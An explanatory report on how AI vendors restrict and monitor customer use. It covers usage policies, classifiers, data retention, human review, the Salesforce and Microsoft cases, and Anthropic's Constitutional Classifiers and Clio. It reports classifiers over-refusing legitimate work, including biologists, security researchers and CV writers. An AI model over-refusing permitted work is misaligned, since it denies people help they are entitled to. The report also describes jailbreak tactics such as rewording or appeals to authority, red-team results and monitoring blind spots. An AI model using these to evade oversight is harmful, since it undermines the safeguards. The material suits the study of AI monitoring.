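# How AI vendors restrict and monitor what customers do with their models

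## How vendors limit what customers may do with an AI model

Companies that sell access to AI models restrict how customers use them. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google all publish lists of forbidden uses, watch for breaches, and warn or cut off people who commit them. Websites, schools and public libraries adopted such rules long before companies began selling chatbots.

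The vendor is the company that sells or serves the model. Its customers include individuals who use an app and organisations that buy the model or build a product on it. For example, a bank that puts an assistant on its website is a business customer, and a person who types a question into that assistant is an end user. The vendor's usage policy, which many companies call an acceptable use policy, lists the uses that the vendor forbids outright or allows only under certain conditions.

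Vendors make their usage policies binding through terms of service or a copyright licence, as Klyman found in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). Anyone who opens an account accepts the terms, which include the usage policy by reference. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for example, incorporated it in a single sentence alongside several other policies. Vendors that let people download a model attach the restrictions to its licence instead. A business customer's end users may have no agreement with the vendor, so the customer answers for them. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, for example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes customers responsible for what their end users put into a model and what they get out of it. Large companies, unlike individuals, can sometimes negotiate looser terms.

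### One request, from rule to appeal

Suppose a woman who trains hospital staff in computer security wants to know how many of them would fall for a fake email. She asks a chatbot to write one that appears to come from the payroll office and prompts the reader to enter a password. The case is invented, but vendors describe each of the steps that follow.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", and the wording of her request doesn't distinguish it from a thief's.

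Vendors also build parts of the policy into the model during training. For GPT-4, Klyman notes, OpenAI removed some erotic material from the training data and trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. One stated purpose is to make forbidden answers rarer. The model therefore probably refuses the trainer's first request, which delays her by a minute but doesn't affect her account. If she rewords the request as a classroom exercise, the model may write the email. Klyman cites research in which uncommon dialects and appeals to authority got models to break their developers' policies.

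Vendors use automated detection to catch forbidden uses that other safeguards miss. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists tools including blocklists, hash-matching (which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) and classifiers, which automatically score a request, an answer or a whole account for signs of a forbidden use. Some classifiers run while the model is answering and can block the answer; others search stored conversations afterwards. For example, by the end of the afternoon the trainer has asked for thirty versions of her email, one for each department, and her account's score crosses the vendor's threshold.

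The next step is human review, in which a staff member reads the flagged conversation and decides what to do. OpenAI says only that its team "may" review flagged content, so it could impose penalties without human review. In this example, a reviewer does read the conversation and finds thirty emails designed to steal passwords and no sign of a hospital.

The reviewer can send a warning, limit the account or close it. OpenAI considers how severe the violation is and whether there were earlier ones. Google notifies users of confirmed violations, and users who repeatedly violate its rules can lose access to their wider Google account as well as the AI product. In our example, the reviewer bans the account.

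The trainer appeals and attaches a letter from the hospital. OpenAI promises to reverse a penalty when an appeal succeeds, but it does not promise to give reasons for every penalty. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026) sets a target of ten business days for reviewing appeals, with longer for complex ones. The trainer gets her account back. The ban was a false positive, meaning that the vendor wrongly treated a legitimate use as a breach. A better classifier would not have helped, because the letter that cleared her was never in the conversation.

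### What the vendor can see

These steps after training work only if the vendor, or someone acting for it, can examine the traffic. How much it can examine depends on how the customer accesses the model.

A vendor sees more of what customers do in a consumer app than anywhere else. Under zero data retention, the vendor stores neither prompts nor answers after delivering the answer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* rules out this arrangement for the company's free and paid consumer plans. Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if automated systems flag it.

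A programming interface, or API, lets a business customer's software send requests to the model. If the hospital trainer had used another company's training product, her thirty requests would have reached the vendor under that company's account, mixed with other users' requests. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts, answers and classifier results. Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs, but in exchange they must enforce the policy on their own users. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw this exemption for particular models, after written notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

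Many organisations buy models through a cloud account rather than directly from the vendor. Amazon Bedrock, for example, resells the models of several vendors. According to AWS's *Data retention*, if a customer sets retention to "none", Amazon doesn't write prompts or answers to lasting storage or pass them to the model's vendor. Classifiers can still score requests as they pass through, and in the spring of 2026 AWS allowed for sharing anonymised classifier metrics with vendors. A vendor might learn from these metrics that fraud requests were rising, but it would not learn about the trainer.

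Under zero retention, a system discards each request as it finishes, so a vendor cannot see whether a customer has generated one fake payroll email or thirty, which would be more suspicious. Anthropic gave this reason when it made 30 days of retention a condition of using Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and it has extended the condition to the model's successors, according to its *Covered Models*. At first, Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where staff could read them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Amazon has since dropped that condition, and the content now stays with AWS, whose staff carry out the human review that Anthropic requires.

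Banks, hospitals and law firms still had trouble reconciling retention with their duties of confidentiality. In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies' rules. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that search across related requests while the content stays in storage that the customer controls or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. Anthropic followed in September with a similar plan, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under that plan, customers can keep logs in their own cloud storage, and Anthropic's software searches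 the logs for signs of serious misuse and sends any flags to the customer's security team. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention.

Under zero retention, human review moves from the vendor to the customer. This works well when a thief has stolen a bank's login details, but much less well when the bank's own management has decided on the misuse. Anthropic keeps some control because it still applies its usage policy and real-time classifiers to zero-retention traffic, and it stores the classifier results.

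Anyone can copy an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, and run the model on their own machines. The vendor cannot see what users do with their copies, and it has no logs to search or accounts to close. Copies keep the model's trained tendency to refuse some requests, though a user with some skill can train it away. A licence may forbid generating a fake payroll email, but the vendor has hardly any means of finding out when someone does.

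### Developers' policies in 2024

Kevin Klyman, a researcher at Stanford, collected the policies of 30 AI developers as they stood in April 2024. Twelve of the developers released the weights of their main model. He read each policy line by line and counted a restriction for a developer only if its policy named it in nearly the same words as the others. He found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic had 69, OpenAI had 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six.

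Disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, child sexual abuse or other harm to children in 21, political content in nine, and weapons in seven. All 30 policies also forbade illegal content in general, so a developer could ban child abuse material without naming it. Because the counts measure how explicit the policies were, not how strict, the gap between disinformation and child abuse seems too little to support Klyman's suggestion that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability.

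Some restrictions protected the developer's business. Six developers explicitly barred customers from using model outputs to train other models, and another 16 barred them from building a competing service. Other restrictions were so broad that they covered harmless work. Meta prohibited using its Llama 2 model in connection with operating "heavy machinery" but did not define the term, so a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands could plausibly have violated the ban.

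Klyman found little data on enforcement. Of the 14 developers whose transparency reports he drew on, ten disclosed some general details about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a justification. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman suspected that some firms published a policy mainly as public relations, since an unenforced policy places no burden on them. Whether or not he was right in 2024, his suspicion does not describe Anthropic now. The company reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic 2026), though that total does not show how many of the bans were correct.

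### OpenAI's policy since 20 November 2026

OpenAI announced its current policy on 21 October 2026 and put it into force on 20 November. Much of it matches OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect that October. Customers may not use the company's models for making threats, promoting suicide or self-harm, developing weapons, breaking into other people's systems or gambling with real money. They may not build facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, score individuals on their social behaviour, or infer employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. They also may not use the models for political campaigning or academic cheating.

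In 2025 OpenAI forbade the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional took part. OpenAI's new wording forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others without a professional, and it bars any suggestion that the AI holds credentials. The rule now clearly applies to a company that sells an AI lawyer, but not to a person who asks ChatGPT about their own lease, since that person isn't building a tool.

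OpenAI has broadened its rule on high-stakes automation. The 2025 version required human review of automated "decisions" in areas such as housing, employment, credit and medicine. The new version covers "actions", which OpenAI defines to include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. Models now carry out tasks as well as give answers, and under the older wording a business customer could have argued that an AI agent that filed a form had not made a decision.

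OpenAI now requires customers to get its review and approval for law enforcement uses, as it already did for national security and intelligence uses. Approved customers must still preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and must respect OpenAI's prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI also now states in the policy that it may exempt a particular partner from certain rules for a particular use, under written terms if necessary.

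A new part of the document covers training other models. Customers may not use OpenAI's models or their outputs to produce training material for a substitute, or to grade, rank or filter such material, even on someone else's behalf. These rules are aimed at distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Customers may still use the models for research, benchmarking and ordinary software development. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents this part as a clarification of existing restrictions. That is partly accurate, since Klyman counted OpenAI among the developers that already barred competing services in 2024. But the 2025 usage policy did not mention training other models, and the new text is far more detailed than a ban on competing.

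OpenAI now requires prior approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not for apps that only use a model to run their own features. This partly reverses a change from November 2022, when OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and monitored what they did instead.

### What the law requires

OpenAI acknowledges that US law requires AI vendors to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and it sends its reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for them. OpenAI scans the images and files that API customers submit and keeps any image flagged by its classifier for manual review, even if the customer has zero data retention.

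That duty does not cover a fraudster or a user who describes a plan to shoot people. A vendor therefore uses its own rules and judgement to decide whether to make a police referral, which is a report it makes on its own initiative about a user it thinks may harm others.

Other governments ask for more. Britain's Online Safety Act requires the services it regulates to address illegal content and content harmful to children, and OpenAI takes complaints from British users who think it has failed to do so. Chinese rules adopted in July 2023 require providers to respond to illegal use by warning users, limiting functions or suspending service, and guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, including "subvert[ing] state power". According to Klyman's 2024 reading, the European Union's AI Act requires vendors of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies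 to regulators and to the firms that build on the models, but does not require vendors to enforce those policies.

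## How software and cloud vendors have restricted customers: Salesforce and Microsoft

Vendors of ordinary business software have usage policies too. Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep customer records and run online shops, and in 2019 it barred customers from using that software to sell certain guns. Microsoft rents out storage and computing power through its cloud service, Azure, and in 2025 it cut off some of the services it supplied to an Israeli intelligence unit. Online shop software and cloud storage don't refuse requests as a trained model does, so each vendor had to judge what a customer was doing with a general-purpose tool.

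### Salesforce's rule on firearms

Salesforce added a clause to its acceptable use policy in April 2019 without announcing it. The clause barred customers worldwide from using its services to "transact online sales" of certain firearms and parts to private citizens, as Fox Business reported in *Salesforce.com Won't Sell Software to Some Gun-Selling Companies*.

Salesforce (2025) kept the clause in the July 2025 version of its policy. The list of weapons includes automatic firearms, 3D-printed guns, guns without serial numbers and magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Many semi-automatic guns are listed only if they have certain features. For example, a semi-automatic rifle that takes a detachable magazine is listed only if it also has at least one named feature, such as a pistol grip or a folding stock. Ordinary bolt-action hunting rifles aren't on the list. The clause covers only sales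 to private buyers, so a dealer may use Salesforce to sell any of these weapons to a police force.

The Washington Post made the rule public in a report that the Daily Herald also ran, as *How tech giant is wading into fight over Second Amendment*. The report's main example was Camping World, a retailer that sold semi-automatic guns through its Gander Outdoor business. Salesforce had advertised it as a leading customer. A financial analyst estimated that Camping World spent more than $1 million a year on Salesforce's online shop software. Changing supplier could have cost double that, because the company would have had to move its data, reconfigure its systems and retrain its staff. Salesforce applied the rule to existing customers only when their contracts expired, and said only a small number of them were affected.

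Read literally, the clause let a retailer sell rifles over the counter, or through another company's software, and keep using Salesforce for tents and boots. That made it narrower than the Post's description, in which retailers had to give up either the rifles or the software. Salesforce has since replaced "transact online sales" with "commercially advertise or sell", which also covers a retailer that advertises rifles through Salesforce but sells them elsewhere. Any violation now counts as a material breach, which normally lets the other side end the agreement.

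Salesforce gave little explanation for the rule, saying that it had reviewed similar policies in its industry and talked to stakeholders, according to Gizmodo's *Salesforce Bars Companies From Using Its Software to Sell Military-Style Firearms*. Shopify, whose software ran more than 800,000 online shops, had adopted one such policy in 2018, barring sales of similar weapons. Salesforce's co-chief executive, Marc Benioff, had called for a ban on the AR-15 rifle the day after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. He declined to comment on the new rule, so it is hard to tell how much his own views influenced it.

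Gun groups objected that Salesforce was using its size to restrict a lawful trade. The Washington Examiner's *Salesforce restricts services to gun vendors* quotes Mark Oliva of the National Shooting Sports Foundation, a trade group, who accused such companies of trying to "choke off" a constitutional right by making business difficult. The Citizens Committee for the Right to Keep and Bear Arms called the rule "corporate coercion". The Second Amendment restrains governments, not software companies, so the strength of these complaints depends on how easily a retailer could switch to another vendor. Camping World could have switched, but it might have cost $2 million, and Shopify's rule had already removed one alternative.

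Some legislators have responded to restrictions of this kind by using public contracts. Since 2021, the Texas Government Code's *Prohibition on Contracts with Companies That Discriminate Against Firearm and Ammunition Industries* has generally barred public bodies from signing contracts worth $100,000 or more with companies unless they promise in writing not to discriminate against gun businesses. But the law exempts a platform's established policies against listing or selling firearms, so Salesforce's rule may well be allowed. U.S. Senator Steve Daines has introduced a similar bill in three successive Congresses, most recently in January 2025, according to his office's *Daines Leads Bill to Defend Firearm Businesses and the Second Amendment*.

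Salesforce could easily check whether a customer was following its rule, because an online gun shop lists its stock on a public website.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had a much harder time finding out what its customer was doing. It sells software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation, to Israel's Ministry of Defense. By the spring of 2025, employees were asking whether the Israeli military had used these products to harm civilians in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to establish further facts. Interviews with dozens of employees and a study of documents had produced no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

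Three months later, Microsoft faced trouble over data stored on its own servers. In *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, published in the Guardian on 6 August, Davies and Abraham (2025) reported that Yossi Sariel, the commander of the Israeli military's surveillance agency, Unit 8200, had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for giving the unit a separate area within Azure. The unit then built a system that recorded millions of Palestinians' mobile phone calls each day in Gaza and the West Bank.

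Intelligence sources cited in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) said Unit 8200 turned to Azure because it lacked the capacity to store a whole population's calls itself. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, though that figure doesn't show how much of the data was phone calls.

Microsoft opened a second inquiry on 15 August and gave it to the law firm Covington & Burling. It also said its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. It had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including ones for cloud storage and AI services.

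Covington's lawyers worked from Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, and did not open the stored files. Smith cited the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services as evidence. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". According to Microsoft's later *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company also let the ministry argue that its use was within the terms.

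Microsoft presumably had most of these records in May, when it found nothing. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, a comparison of three technology companies by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, attributes the failure partly to staff: "those who knew most told the least." Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* gives this some support, reporting that Microsoft's engineers were told not to refer to Unit 8200 by name. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli office, Alon Haimovich, left after an investigation team flew in from abroad. The team was looking into a claim that local managers hadn't been fully open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Microsoft has not confirmed that account. Its notice, *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026), praised Haimovich's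 record and said he was starting a new career in technology and AI.

### Business records and automated scanning

A cloud vendor's business records show how much storage a customer uses, in which country and alongside which other services. They don't show whether the stored files are intercepted calls, drone footage or payroll backups. Employees' emails can reveal the purpose, but only if somebody wrote it down. Opening the files would have settled the matter, but Smith said Microsoft chose not to on principle. He didn't claim that it was technically unable to. He also pointed out that privacy has business value. If Microsoft searched a ministry's files after a newspaper story, hospitals and banks might worry that it would search theirs too.

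When an AI model runs in the cloud, by contrast, the vendor's computers have to process each prompt to answer it, so the vendor can also check each prompt with a classifier.

On Amazon Bedrock, classifiers label flagged content by type of harm and level of confidence, and AWS looks for recurring behaviour in the results. This process is fully automated, apart from the human review that Anthropic requires for some models. When the system identifies a possible violation, AWS may email the customer to ask about its use of the service. A customer that doesn't reply, or can't or won't comply, may lose access. AWS doesn't keep the prompts in this process, so it has little evidence for checking whether the customer's answer is true. If it detects images of child sexual abuse, it blocks the request at once and may report it to the authorities.

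Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models and others on its own cloud servers, and the models' makers don't receive customers' prompts. Microsoft filters prompts and answers for harmful content in real time. A separate system looks for patterns of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers if it finds signs of one. An AI model normally reviews the sample first, without storing it. If a person needs to review it, Microsoft stores the flagged material in the same region as the customer's service. The reviewer must be an authorised employee with a manager's approval, and retrieves individual requests by number. For services in the European Economic Area, the reviewer must also be based there.

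Customers who handle very confidential material can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", under which Microsoft stores nothing for human review. They can check in their account settings that logging is off. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. Automated review can continue, though Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. If the system finds severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Large organisations can therefore get the exemption most easily, although they are also the customers best able to misuse a model on a large scale.

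Scanning of this kind might not have caught Unit 8200 either. An intelligence agency might ask a hosted model to translate a recorded call in which a woman tells her son what to buy for dinner. The prompt contains no threat, incitement or request for a weapon, so a classifier for harmful content has nothing to flag. The harm lies in how the agency obtained the call and how many others it holds. Pattern detection might pick up millions of such requests from one account, but a company that translates customer service calls could produce a similar pattern. A reviewer would need to read some of the calls or know who the customer was to tell the two apart. But a defence ministry with its own Microsoft account team would meet at least one condition for switching human review off.

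Customers can also run models from Microsoft's catalogue on virtual machines that they manage themselves, an option Microsoft calls managed compute. The model still runs in Microsoft's data centres, but the customer controls the infrastructure around it. Microsoft can therefore probably see the customer's activity about as well as it could see Unit 8200's storage, rather than as well as it can see prompts on its hosted service.

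### After the cut-off

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's August article, before the inquiry had finished, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on AWS, according to BHRRC's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, an extract from the newspaper's September report. Amazon did not comment. Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after the article appeared. Berger notes that Israeli military officials told local reporters the unit had backed up its data and lost no operational capability. They had an obvious motive for saying so, but the unit had weeks to copy the data before Microsoft acted, so the claim is believable and the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft.

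By May 2026, other defence units had also moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software, according to estimates reported by Globes. Amazon and Google won the Israeli government's main cloud contract, Nimbus, in 2021, and their agreements are believed to make it difficult for them to cut off the government on their own initiative. If so, the ministry has replaced a supplier that could enforce its usage policy with two that would find it harder to do so. Berger expects other security agencies to become more wary of foreign suppliers if vendors cut off access more often. Control over a military customer's use was also at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

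Microsoft has kept the ministry as a customer. After the September decision, Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, including for military purposes. The contract is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and Globes reported that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

Microsoft published its final report on the affair in June 2026 and promised closer checks before signing national security contracts, a review of how it handles employees' security clearances outside the United States, regular policy reviews and more guidance for staff. Employees can now also report concerns anonymously through a channel called Trusted Technology Review. None of these measures involves looking at customers' content, so Microsoft will still depend on people who know what a customer is doing to tell it, though it may now hear from its own employees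 before a newspaper reports the problem.

Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) complains that the report does not explain the inquiry's methods or specific findings. The criticism of the methods is slightly unfair, since Microsoft said that the lawyers used business data and did not examine the ministry's content. The complaint is right about the findings, because Microsoft repeated that the evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting but never said which ones.

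Some employees had been protesting publicly since before the cut-off. They interrupted Microsoft's developer conference in May 2025, and in August protesters set up an encampment at its headquarters near Seattle and entered Smith's office. Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests that year. The investor group said the firings appeared retaliatory and warned that they could discourage employees from reporting abuses internally, which would weaken the reporting channel Microsoft has since created. A year after the encampment, its organisers still wanted Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

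The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has asked the data protection regulator in Ireland, where Microsoft has its European headquarters, to act over the stored calls, according to BHRRC's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. The complaint could lead the regulator to order Microsoft to hand over information, which journalists and shareholders cannot do.

Shareholders have tried to get more disclosure by voting. At the annual meeting in December 2025, they voted on a proposal for Microsoft to assess how well it prevents customers from using its AI and cloud products to violate human rights. The board replied that Microsoft already had a "robust" programme in line with United Nations principles, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025). GeekWire reported that the two main firms that advise investors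 on such votes disagreed, with Institutional Shareholder Services in favour and Glass Lewis against. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, campaigned against the proposal as a politically motivated attempt to single out Israel. The proposal lost with 26.34% of the vote, according to Microsoft's published results (2025). Its supporters argue that a company shares responsibility for abuses its technology makes possible. They have filed it again for the meeting on 8 December 2026. The investors behind it now hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million the year before.

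## How Anthropic finds and bans accounts that break its rules

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as in the previous six months. It can usually check the text of its customers' requests, whereas Microsoft had to work out what Unit 8200 was doing from business records and emails. Some of Anthropic's checks run while Claude is writing an answer, and others search stored conversations later. A team of investigators also looks for organised groups.

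### Checks during a conversation

According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are Claude models instructed or further trained, each to detect particular types of harm. Several can run at once. On its own products, Anthropic also uses hash-matching to find known child abuse images among uploads.

Anthropic often responds to a flag with something milder than a ban. For example, if a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam, the system can add instructions to Claude's prompt that steer the answer away from spam. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops Claude from answering at all. Anthropic considers warning the user or closing the account when it finds a pattern of violations.

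### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detail about the classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The researchers started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and allow. (Anthropic uses the same word for the document that guides Claude's training.) The chemistry rules, for instance, allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals.

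A model without safety training then wrote example questions and answers for each rule. The researchers varied these by translating and rephrasing them, and trained two classifiers on the results. One classifier checked the user's prompt. The other scored Claude's answer after every token (a word or part of a word), so it could stop a harmful answer partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was unusable as a product.

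The researchers then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, with many more examples of harmless content. In automated tests, the guarded model blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for a model that relied on its training alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These good results come from a different system from the one that people had spent thousands of hours attacking. A bug bounty programme found one universal method of attack, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

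*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a redesign of the system that needs much less computation. As Claude processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The new system's first stage is a "probe" that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means that the exchange resembles harmful ones from the probe's training. Because Claude has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. On one open-weight model, for example, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

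One alarming word could raise the probe's score, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. Each training conversation had a single label, which could have taught the probe to give high scores to the harmless opening of a harmful conversation. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful.

If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a second classifier reads the user's prompt and Claude's answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

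final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose a chemistry student asks about solvents. The probe gives the exchange a score of 2, leaning towards harmful, and the second classifier gives it −3, leaning towards harmless. The final score is −0.25, so with a cut-off of zero the student would get an answer. On real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier.

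Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the new system, over an estimated 1,736 hours. The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers found one such attack, and it did not get answers to all eight questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. At that rate, they would have found about four in the new system, but with such small numbers the improvement could partly be luck.

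The researchers also ran the new system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning on 1 December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or one in 2,000. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design again for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third. Two other designs they tried refused even less, at 0.036% and 0.038%, but cost more to run. The 0.05% includes any queries the system was right to refuse, so the share it wrongly refused is at most 0.05%.

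The new system uses 3.5% as much computing power as the older design, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic can also choose to accept more false positives. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate biologists but judged that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic says it also set Fable 5's classifiers to block a wider range of harmless and low-risk requests than on other models. Some of the people affected were doing legitimate security work.

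More than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to the weaker model, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, so fewer than one in 20 had a switch. This isn't directly comparable with Sonnet's figure of one query in 2,000, because a session can contain many queries, but Fable's users probably ran into the classifiers much more often than Sonnet's did.

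### Checks on stored conversations

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic tries to tell the two apart.

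A model first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, though the interaction itself may run to hundreds of thousands. From up to several hundred of these summaries, usually all from one user, it then writes a report on what the user seems to be doing. The report rates the possible harm and cites specific interactions as evidence. If a staff member agrees that the report suggests a violation, they read those interactions and a random sample of the user's others. For the hospital trainer, the report would probably describe thirty fake payroll emails as one pattern and point the reviewer to them.

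Staff compared a set of the summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues also tested how well the ratings for whole accounts matched human judgement, which matters more for bans, but they didn't publish the results. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions hadn't mentioned them. Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful behaviour it found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

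These checks need stored text, and Anthropic can keep conversations with its most capable models beyond the usual 30 days if they are part of a safety investigation. Anthropic says it logs every time a person looks at the retained data, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

### Clio: finding patterns across accounts

Anthropic uses another system, Clio, to find patterns across many accounts without having staff read each conversation. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described how it works in *Clio*. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as "write search keywords about garden furniture". Clio converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for descriptions that have similar meanings. It then groups the descriptions using a standard method called k-means clustering. A model gives each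 group a title and a summary, and arranges the groups into broader categories. Staff can browse the result as a map or a tree.

Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them to abuse the service, and removed them. Clio also led staff to accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play, and to others that were reselling access to Claude.

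To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread across 20 known topics. Clio assigned them to the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects, which matter most for enforcement. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the test data, because the model that wrote the conversations was evasive about harmful subjects and some of the topics overlapped.

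Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Clio analyzes conversations after they happen, so it doesn't add any refusals. Tamkin and colleagues give examples of abuse that it uncovered, but they don't say how many bans it led to or how many of the banned accounts Anthropic would have caught anyway.

To protect privacy in research on how people use Claude, the model leaves private details out of its descriptions and summaries, Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, about 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the group summaries. An outside study, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), later examined how someone might extract private information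 from Clio's output.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches some of these protections off. It keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check and can trace results back to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff can see them. This is probably unavoidable, since staff can't ban an account they can't identify. But the privacy test above is therefore weak evidence of how well the version used for enforcement protects privacy.

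When Clio puts accounts in a suspicious group, Anthropic's staff investigate before banning any of them, because a group that looks like fraudsters might include a novelist writing about fraud. Clio can't reliably find a single dangerous user, because it detects behaviour that many conversations share.

Clio can also help find false positives. The researchers took a sample of conversations, had a model rate how worrying each one was, and compared the ratings with the results of Anthropic's safety classifiers. The ratings broadly matched the classifiers' results, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations. But the classifiers had wrongly flagged many people who wanted help with a CV, possibly because CVs are full of personal details. They had also flagged players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons who were discussing how much damage their characters could do.

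### Investigations of organised misuse

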